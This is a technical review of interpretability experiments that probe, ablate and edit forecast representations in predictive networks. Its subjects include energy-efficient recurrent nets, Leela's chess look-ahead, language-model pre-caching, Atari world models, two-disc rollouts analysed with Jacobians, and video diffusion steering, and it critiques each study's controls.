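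An experimenter could intervene while the ball is hidden and measure when it reappears. Adding 1 to the position of a ball with speed 2 should make it reappear half a step early, however long it still has to travel. Changing its velocity should have a larger effect the more time it has left behind the screen.

### When a new frame arrives

Hiding the ball also prevents new frames from correcting the edit, which they can do when the ball is visible. If the forecast returns to normal after a new frame, the edited unit may still have had an effect, so experimenters should check the forecast both before and after the frame arrives.

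How long an edit lasts also depends on what a frame reveals. An edit to the ball's position may disappear at the next frame, which shows where the ball is. An edit to its velocity can last longer because a single frame doesn't show velocity. If a recurrent network updates its velocity estimate by averaging the old value with the latest displacement, an edit of 1 shrinks to 0.5 after one new frame and 0.25 after two. An explicit forecast of the next frame is out of date as soon as that frame arrives, although the resulting error may still affect what follows.

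### Prediction units and error units

Lotter and colleagues built PredNet with separate modules for predictions and errors. In other networks, researchers have to find out which units hold predictions and which hold errors. If a network forecasts that a ball will be at position 12, a prediction unit holds 12 whether the next frame shows the ball at 12 or at 13. An error unit holds 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The error unit's value depends on both the new frame and the earlier forecast, so a probe may find information about both in it.

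Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, looked for such a division in networks that they had trained to save energy. Each network received ten images of handwritten digits in counting order, starting at a random digit and continuing from 9 to 0. The next digit was therefore predictable, but the handwriting wasn't. The network had 784 units, each driven by one pixel:

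a(t) = W·h(t − 1) + x(t)

h(t) = ReLU(a(t))

Here x is the image, h the units' output and W the connections between units, the only part that training could change. Training minimised the average absolute value of a. Since the network can't alter the image, it can only reduce a's size by making the internal drive, W·h(t − 1), cancel the image as it arrives. Saving energy and predicting the input are therefore almost the same task here, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. The objective doesn't specify that different units should take on different jobs.

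They identified the two kinds of unit as follows:

- *Prediction units.* Training pushes every a towards zero, so a unit that stays away from zero presumably has some use. For each digit, they took the median of a unit's a at the end of the sequence and a range of 2.576 standard deviations on either side, estimated in a way that outliers hardly affect. If this range excluded zero for at least one digit, they counted the unit as a prediction unit.
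- *Error units.* They replaced the second-to-last digit with one that broke the order. If a unit's average response differed enough from its response in normal sequences, by a 99 percent criterion, they counted it as an error unit.

The criterion for error units isolates surprise only if both kinds of sequence show the same digit. Otherwise, a unit could meet the criterion because the pixel it responds to changed.

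On average, a network had 16.7 prediction units and 552 error units, and a few units belonged to both groups. The prediction units were mostly near the edges of the image, where the pixels are nearly always black, and the error units were nearer the center.

Ali and colleagues then set the output of all the prediction units to zero while the network ran. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other units chosen at random. They repeated this in ten trained networks and measured energy use, defined as one third unit activity and two thirds transmission between units.

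In intact networks, energy use kept falling as the sequence went on, but in networks without the prediction units it fell after the first image and then levelled off. Control lesions had little effect. The internal drive explains the plateau. It normally became a sharper negative of the coming digit as the sequence progressed, but when the prediction units were removed it remained a blur resembling the median of all the digits, which is the best guess a network can make without information about its place in the sequence.

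The internal drive is a real one-step forecast because it depends only on earlier images, so the result is more specific than a rise in error. But the controls matched only the number of units. Ali and colleagues had selected the prediction units for activity that stays away from zero, so zeroing them may have been a bigger intervention than zeroing random units. Still, the size of the intervention alone doesn't easily explain why the lesioned networks kept making the initial blurred prediction and lost only the later improvement.

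They also propose that error units inhibit each other and so provide faster prediction. A loop through the prediction units takes two steps, but energy use already drops after one. Inhibition from error units was strongest early in the sequence, while inhibition from prediction units grew as the sequence went on. The evidence for this fast mechanism is its timing, and lesioning the error units would test it more directly.

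The main result held for small color photographs shown in a fixed order of categories. On average, only 1.8 of the 3,072 units in those networks were prediction units, but removing them still stopped energy use from falling.

Calling these units "prediction units" doesn't show which of the four roles they play. In counting order, 7 always comes before 8, so "the digit is now 7" and "the next digit is 8" carry the same information. The units might hold the current place in the sequence, which the connections then use to compute the next image. Sequences that sometimes count down would help distinguish a code for the current digit from a forecast of the next one, since a 7 could then lead to an 8 or a 6.

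### Future moves in a chess network

A chess game's future is much harder to compute from its present than a rolling ball's. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that chooses moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network receives only the current board, has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and outputs a probability for every legal move. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles with one winning move and a known best continuation. Leela solved all of them, while a weaker version did not.

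For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activity from the altered board into the original, one square and layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55.

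They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing the single attention value that connects those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 values together had a much smaller effect.

A probe on the chess network Leela predicted where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. The current board determines the best continuation, much as position and velocity determine the next position. But the low baseline shows that a simple probe can't compute that continuation from the board, so Leela must have done most of the calculation.

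The patches replace all the activity at a square, so on their own they can't show that the activity represents a future move. The case for look-ahead depends on the patches, the attention head and the probe together. Jenner and colleagues say they tested only unusually complex positions and don't know the exact algorithm.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis and reports that Leela can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead. This range depends strongly on the position, and the network considers several possible lines of play. A single horizon profile for each network would hide these differences between positions.

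An explicit forecast can also exist without determining the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer but gets wrong in its final output. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, and cutting the same attention value often lowered the correct move's odds. They suspected that the late layers favor safe play, because most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

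On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The steering also worked better than random vectors, although Sandmann and colleagues don't explain how the network implements its preference for safety. A video network could similarly compute a bounce in its middle layers and still draw a ball that goes straight on. A researcher who checked only the predicted frame would then miss the forecast.

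### Information stored for later predictions

Language models predict one token at a time, yet probes can recover information about later tokens from their hidden states. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. The toy network's velocity is a breadcrumb because the one-step forecast and all the longer ones use it.

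To separate the two explanations, they trained "myopic" models, in which the error on a later token can't adjust the hidden states at earlier positions. Such a model has no training signal for pre-caching. They first tried an artificial task that rewards it. At each step n, the model receives a random number x and a switch z, and has to output

y(n) = z(n)·[sin(10x(n − 1)) + … + sin(10x(n − 10))] + (1 − z(n))·x(n)

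Computing sin(10x) as soon as x arrives helps with later answers, although the current answer never needs it. An ordinary two-layer transformer did this. With z switched on 30 percent of the time, its error (scaled by that share) was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe could read sin(10x) after the first layer, and it couldn't have computed the value from x because the two have almost no correlation.

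On ordinary text, myopic training raised a GPT-2 model's loss only slightly, from 3.28 with normal training to 3.40. A version that couldn't look back at earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward, but the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories (2.53 against 3.29). Their method may partly explain why the gap is larger. Their version of myopic training also stops the weights that read earlier positions from learning through those positions, whereas Wu and colleagues let them learn. Rofin and colleagues' myopic model may therefore do worse because it can't use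 earlier positions properly, even if nothing needed to be stored in advance.

They add a third explanation, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature useful at one position also appears at others where it isn't. Video networks typically reuse their weights across the image and over time, so a unit might likewise compute a forecast in places where the rest of the network doesn't use it.

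Myopic training, which blocks the training signal from later errors, would be harder to interpret in a recurrent video network than in a transformer. A transformer can access earlier frames directly, but a recurrent network has to store information about the previous frame to compute speed. Myopic training could remove that memory along with any forecasts.

For models that are already trained, Rofin and colleagues use a measure close to a horizon profile. They ablate a feature at one position and compare the effects on the model's predictions:

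Q = (sum of the effects on later tokens) / (effect on the next token)

Over three steps, the toy network's v1 would score (1 + 1.5)/0.5 = 5, p would score 2 and f would score 0. The comparison isn't exact. The language model receives a real token before each new prediction, so Q also depends on whether an effect survives new input. In Gemma 2 2B, features related to code and other formal material were more likely to have an extremely high or low Q.

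How far ahead the hidden state carries information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that for text generated by a formal grammar, the hidden state carried information mainly about the next few tokens, and steadily less about later ones. For finding a path through a graph, the information about later tokens remained comparatively high. These results measure shared information, so they don't show whether the model uses it.

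Rofin and colleagues tested whether features with a high Q make later tokens decodable. They trained linear maps from Gemma's hidden state to tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions those maps used. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance. In Gemma, decoding later tokens relied more on features that mainly affect the next token than on features whose effects come later.

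## Following an edited state through a predicted sequence

An edit can change the next predicted frame without changing anything the network carries forward to the frame after it. A stricter test is to work out a specific alternative sequence in advance, edit the state once, and check whether the network goes on to predict that sequence without further edits.

Suppose a recurrent version of the toy network carries the ball's position p and velocity v from step to step. At each step it adds v to p and draws the ball at p + s, where s is a drawing offset that is normally 0 and resets to 0 after each frame. The ball is at 10 with velocity 2, and the edit is meant to make the network predict the future of a ball at 10 with velocity 3.

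| Edit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 added to s | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 added to p | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 1 added to v | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| intended future | 13 | 16 | 19 |

All three edits give the intended position at step 1, so a test on the next frame doesn't distinguish them. By step 3, only the edit to v still gives the intended position.

### Shifting the game state in an Atari model

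*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong so that a game-playing program can practise inside the simulation. IRIS turns each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, each with one of 512 possible values, and predicts the next tokens with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates each frame by gradually removing noise.

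Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. Probes for the paddle and the score were almost perfect, but so were probes on the raw pixels, so those two results are weak evidence about the networks. In IRIS, the probe for the ball already reached 0.83 before the transformer, so the transformer added very little to what a probe could decode about the ball's current position.

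To test whether IRIS uses these codes, Zhang shifted layer 5's activations on Breakout along a probe's weights by an amount α, as Alam did in VideoMAE. In IRIS, however, the edit had to pass through the remaining layers to the model's own output. Zhang measured its effect as the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the shift, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence rose with the size of α (r = 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle), and Zhang concludes that the network uses the representations.

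This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a random direction could give the same result and the experiment includes no random directions. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the dose in almost any direction that affects the output, and over evenly spaced doses starting at 0, the dose and its square correlate at about 0.97. KL divergence also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way, or moved at all.

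The effects were also small. At α = 40 the divergence was 0.002 for the ball, so the shift moved at most about 3 percent of the probability between tokens. For the paddle it was 0.033, about 16 times as large, which Zhang takes as a sign that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But the same α can move the decoded positions of the ball and paddle by different distances, because scaling each probe's weights to length 1 removes the information about distance.

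The experiment measures the edit's effect only on the next tokens. In a rollout, IRIS builds each new frame from the tokens it has already produced, so an edit that changes no token does not affect later frames unless the edited activity stays in memory. A more informative version would shift the ball's position by a known number of pixels, turn the predicted tokens back into frames, and track the ball through the rollout.

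### Two discs and one changed velocity

Liu and Chen followed an edit through a rollout. In their deterministic simulation, two discs bounce off each other and off the walls of a square arena. At each visible step, the network receives both discs' positions and velocities with small random errors, along with markers for identity and visibility, instead of pixels. Because it is given the velocities, it doesn't have to work them out from several frames, as a video network would.

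The network receives observations at steps 0 to 4, none at steps 5 and 6, and one more at step 7. Its hidden state has 192 numbers, 64 for each disc and 64 shared. The design resembles the world model of Hafner and colleagues, except that nothing in it is random.

For each sequence, Liu and Chen created a counterfactual version with the same history and the same observation noise. At step 7, they raised or lowered one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, while velocities in the data typically vary by about 0.3. The simulator then computed the true future from the changed state. This gives an exact reference for what the edited network should predict, including collisions that now happen earlier, later or not at all.

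They first checked that the network could predict these futures when it received the changed observation as ordinary input. Without this check, a failed edit could mean only that the network was unable to predict that future. The networks they used for the final test predicted at least 92 percent of cases correctly in every condition.

However, half of the training sequences were counterfactual versions of this kind, so the network had been trained on sudden changes of velocity. Liu and Chen also trained networks without counterfactuals, but built compact edits only for those trained with them. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary training produces a state that one can edit this way.

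### A rank-4 edit, applied once

The edit is confined to r directions in the hidden state, where r is its rank. The procedure has five steps:

1. For 1,024 pairs of sequences, subtract the original hidden state at step 7 from the counterfactual one.
2. Find the r directions that together account for as much as possible of the squared length of these differences. They form the columns of a matrix U.
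3. Fit a linear map that takes the two discs' state (eight numbers) and the requested velocity change (four numbers) and returns r coefficients, c.
4. For a new sequence, compute c and add the edit once: z* = z + Uc.
5. Let the network run for 12 steps without observations or further edits, and compare its predictions with the simulator's counterfactual future.

The map computes the edit from the current state and the request, so this method, unlike ordinary patching, needs no donor run for the new sequence.

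The smallest tested rank that worked was 4 (out of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32). This is roughly as expected, because the requests cover four velocity components, two for each disc. If the hidden state responds roughly linearly to each component, four directions are enough and two aren't. Liu and Chen stress that this number doesn't measure how many dimensions the network's state has. Joseph and colleagues needed dozens of directions to steer motion in V-JEPA 2, but they took theirs from probe weights, whereas these directions come from natural differences between hidden states.

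### How strong the result is

A case counted as a success only if it met five thresholds. Four applied to the edited velocity at step 7, the seven other numbers that the edit should leave unchanged, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, and all positions and velocities over the next 12 steps. The fifth, which was rather lenient, tested whether the predicted motion obeyed the simulator's laws. Even in sequences with collisions, it allowed the discs to overlap by about a fifth of their diameter.

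Liu and Chen chose the rank using three trained networks, fixed the procedure, and trained three new networks to test it. A network passed if at least 80 percent of its 256 cases succeeded in each of two conditions, futures without collisions and futures in which the original sequence contains a collision. At least two of the three new networks had to pass.

| New network | Success without collisions | Success with collisions |
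|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Networks 1 and 2 passed, so the result met the rule, set in advance, that at least two of the three networks must pass. This rule is not very demanding, because even if the procedure worked in only half of all trained networks, a sample of three would meet it half the time.

The success rates are hard to interpret because the thresholds are wide compared with most of the edits. If an experimenter requests a velocity change of 0.132 but makes no edit, the error in that velocity is between 0.33 and 0.37 on the study's scale. That is within the threshold of 0.39 for futures without collisions, and the error over the next 12 steps would also be small enough. If the rest of the forecast is accurate, making no edit would therefore count as a success for all but the largest of the three sizes of change.

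The controls therefore matter more than the success rates. None of the three new networks passed with random edits of equal size. A random edit can fail just because it disturbs numbers that should stay the same, so the most informative controls apply the right kind of edit to the wrong disc or at the wrong time. Both of these controls gave the results the plan required. Together with the controls, the result is good evidence that these edits change a particular disc's velocity and that the network carries the change forward.

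The directions and the linear map from step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three networks. Liu and Chen also tested edits to both velocity components of one disc, although the map had been fitted only to single changes. In the typical network, 90.1 percent of these edits succeeded, compared with 97.0 percent when the network received the changed observation directly.

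### The failed position edit

Liu and Chen then tried to shift a disc's position by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 without changing its velocity. At all three sizes, the edited rollouts met the required accuracy in all three development networks, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit. The comparison with edits to the wrong disc also failed in every network.

The wide thresholds probably explain much of this. If both discs keep their velocities, a prediction that ignores even the largest shift has a constant error in one of its eight numbers. On the study's scale, this error averages 0.10 to 0.13 over the rollout, while the main experiment allowed 0.29 for futures without collisions. A test that allows more error than ignoring the edit would cause can't show whether the edit worked. Liu and Chen therefore don't conclude that the network lacks a position code or that nobody could edit it. Finding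 out would require larger shifts or narrower thresholds.

### Carrying an edit forward with Jacobians

*Compact but Moving*, a follow-up by the same researchers, studies what happens to the rank-4 edit once it is inside the network. The main tool is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the hidden state at one step changes the hidden state at the next.

In the recurrent toy network, one step turns (p, v) into (p + v, v). Its Jacobian is

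J = [1 1; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. An edit that adds 1 to v is (0, 1). Multiplying it by J gives (1, 1) after one step, (2, 1) after two and (3, 1) after three, because a faster ball is further along at every step.

| Steps after the edit | Difference in (p, v) | Share in the original direction | Share in the transported direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 100% | 100% |
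| 1 | (1, 1) | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 10% | 100% |

The shares are fractions of squared length. An edit to velocity turns away from its original direction simply because the position also starts to differ from the unedited one, and the Jacobian predicts the new direction.

In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes with the state, so one computes a new one at each step of the unedited rollout and multiplies them in order:

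Φₖ = Jₖ₋₁ · … · J₁ · J₀

If δ₀ is the edit, then Φₖδ₀ is its predicted form after k steps, and ΦₖU gives the transported versions of the four original directions. The actual difference δₖ is the edited hidden state minus the unedited one after k steps. With Qₖ as a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 that span ΦₖU, the two shares are

share in the original subspace = ‖UUᵀδₖ‖² / ‖δₖ‖²

share in the transported subspace = ‖QₖQₖᵀδₖ‖² / ‖δₖ‖²

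The researchers measured both in three trained networks. After one step, 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the edit remained in its original subspace, while the transported subspace captured 86.9 to 97.4 percent. After 12 steps, the figures were 1.4 to 10.6 percent and 87.8 to 98.3 percent. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 192-dimensional state would contain about 2 percent of the edit on average, so in some networks the original subspace held hardly more than chance.

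An experimenter who checked only the edit's original directions one step later could easily conclude that the edit had faded, when the network had moved it to other directions. Adding the same vector at every step is therefore a different intervention from changing the velocity once.

The high capture is less surprising than *Compact but Moving* suggests by describing the edit as a compact structure that moves. In any network with smooth dynamics, the Jacobians predict almost exactly how a small enough edit evolves, so the transported subspace captures nearly all of it. The measurement shows that edits of the tested size are small enough for this to hold approximately, even after 12 steps, but not that this network has an unusual internal organization.

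### Restarting from the predicted edit

To find out whether the captured part also produces the right forecast, the researchers restarted the network partway through the rollout. At step k, they took the unedited hidden state, added the predicted edit Φₖδ₀, and let the network continue. They compared the result with the network's own forecast after receiving the changed observation:

recovery = (error without edit − error after restart) / (error without edit − error after the original edit)

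A recovery of 1 means the restart does as well as the original edit. In nine networks, the median recovery ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and was above 0.85 in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and collision condition. (A tenth network had failed the basic check on its forecasts.) As controls, the researchers tried reversing the edit, directing it at the wrong disc, and using a different direction within the same subspace. Seven of the nine networks met every requirement, including those for the controls.

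The reference in this formula is another forecast by the same network, so recovery measures agreement with what the network would have predicted from a real observation, not agreement with the simulator.

Three long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a different recurrent type, gave similar results, with recoveries of 0.89 to 0.99. They had a 384-dimensional state and needed edits of rank 6. But each edit was the true difference between the counterfactual and original hidden states, projected onto six directions. The LSTM result therefore concerns how a network carries an edit forward, and doesn't show that one could compute the edit from a request.

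### Ranking directions by their effect on the forecast

The Jacobians can also answer a more general question, namely which changes to the hidden state affect the forecast most. Let G(z) be the list of all predicted numbers over the next H steps when the network starts from hidden state z. The *future-response operator* is the matrix of its derivatives:

R = ∂G/∂z

A small edit δ changes the forecast by about Rδ. The rows of R for step k are CₖΦₖ, where Φₖ carries the edit forward k steps and Cₖ converts the hidden state into predicted positions and velocities. With eight predicted numbers at each of eight steps, R has 64 rows and 192 columns, so at least 128 independent edit directions have no first-order effect on these forecasts.

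A singular value decomposition of R orders directions in the hidden state by how much they change the whole forecast. Its right singular vectors are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the singular value of each is the size of the change that it causes. For the recurrent toy network with an added idle unit c, the position forecasts for three steps are p + v, p + 2v and p + 3v, which gives

R = [1 1 0; 1 2 0; 1 3 0]

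| Direction in (p, v, c) | Change in the three forecasts | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.92, 0) | 1.32, 2.23, 3.15 | 4.08 |
| (0.92, −0.40, 0) | 0.51, 0.11, −0.29 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The most influential direction is mostly velocity with some position, because both raise all three forecasts. The least influential is c, which the network never uses. Over a longer horizon, velocity matters more and the top direction moves closer to it. A high-ranking direction may not correspond to any single physical quantity, so the ranking doesn't show which of the four roles a unit plays.

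The researchers tested the ranking on 52 directions per case. These included the directions with the largest predicted effects, directions with a predicted effect of zero, the four directions of the original edit, and 32 random directions from which they had removed the most influential components. They moved the hidden state both ways along each direction, by a tenth of the original edit's size, and measured how much the forecast changed. The predicted and measured rankings agreed almost perfectly, with median rank correlations above 0.999.

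Including directions with the largest and smallest predicted effects makes the ranking easier. Near-perfect agreement is also expected from calculus when the changes are small. The test is still useful because it shows that one matrix can replace 52 pairs of rollouts for a tenth of the edit, though it doesn't show whether this holds for the full edit.

### Where the linear account fails

At full size, the linear prediction was often poor. The researchers compared Rδ₀, with R computed at the unedited state, with the actual change in the forecast over eight steps:

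relative error = ‖actual change − Rδ₀‖ / ‖actual change‖

The linear prediction's median error ranged from 0.19 to 1.16 across the three networks and two collision conditions. Always predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the linear prediction did worse than that in the worst case.

Rδ₀ is attribution patching applied to the whole edit at once. This linear prediction can fail when the edit changes a collision. The derivatives describe small departures from the unedited future, in which the discs collide at a certain moment and angle. If the edit makes them collide earlier or miss each other, the later velocities can be completely different. In all three networks, the linear prediction was worse for sequences with collisions.

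The operator changed between the unedited and edited states. In two of the three networks, its value halfway between the two states also differed clearly from the average of its values at those states, in both conditions. Adding up the local effects at 33 points between the states recovered the full change in the forecast. Any sufficiently accurate calculation would do this, so the result is a check on the arithmetic.

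These errors are compatible with the high recovery after a restart. A restart uses the Jacobians only to carry the edit to step k, after which the full nonlinear network computes the rest of the forecast, whereas the linear prediction replaces the network for all eight steps. A state can therefore be close enough to the right one for the network to continue correctly, even when a linear formula can't predict the result.

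The edit also changed which directions matter most. Their overlap with the most influential directions of the true counterfactual state, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.08 to 0.10 in two networks but by less than 0.01 in the third. This is modest evidence that the edited state becomes more like the one a real observation would have produced, and the effect varies a lot between networks.

### Steering models that generate frames

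Neither of these studies used a network that produces images. The closest interventions in frame-generating models are on video diffusion models, which are harder to compare with a recurrent network because they typically refine all the frames of a clip together. An edit during generation can act on the first and last frames at the same time, so a changed ending doesn't show that the model continued from a changed beginning.

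*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* trained probes for a ball's rolling direction in three video diffusion models and used the probe weights to steer generation. The edit rotated the activity at each location and moment part of the way towards the weights for rightward motion. The experiment used only starting noise from which the ball would roll left without the edit, and kept that noise fixed, so any ball that rolled right did so because of the edit. Steering made the ball roll right instead of left in some of the videos from each model.

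This is better evidence than a change in a probe's output, because the ball visibly rolls the other way. As a control, the researchers steered towards leftward motion, which should not reverse the ball. This would show whether such a disturbance reverses balls regardless of its direction, although random directions would be a more neutral comparison. They also compared steering with a text prompt for a ball rolling right.

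But the researchers kept a separate steering vector for each location and moment. These vectors could insert "ball on the right" directly into the later frames without changing any representation of the ball's motion. In the toy network, this would be like setting the forecasts to 9, 8 and 7 one by one instead of changing v. Editing only the activity for the first few frames would be a stronger test, since the model would then have to produce the rest of the motion itself.

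*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) examines which parts of a video diffusion model matter for physical plausibility. During generation, the researchers added noise to the output of one transformer block at a time, scaled to the block's normal activity. They then converted the finished video back into the model's hidden states and used probes to score its plausibility relative to an undisturbed video generated from the same starting noise.

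An advantage of this measurement is that the probes can register an edit only if it affects the finished video. However, a lower score may only reflect general damage, such as blur that the probes associate with impossible events. Tracking the objects would help rule this out. The noise also isn't designed to produce a particular alternative future, so the experiment can locate influential blocks but can't show what information they carry.

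When Wang and colleagues exchanged the red and blue masses, they came closer to the standard set by the two-disc experiments, because the donor video supplied a specific target future. But they repeated the exchange in every refinement pass, so the model did not have to carry a single change forward on its own.

A recurrent world model like that of Hafner and colleagues would be a more natural choice for repeating the procedure on video, but the counterfactual pairs would need a different design. Liu and Chen could change a disc's velocity at step 7 and leave everything before it identical, because their network receives velocity as a number. Videos that show different speeds must already differ in earlier frames, so the experimenter would have to check that the edit transfers the speed and not information about the disc's earlier positions.
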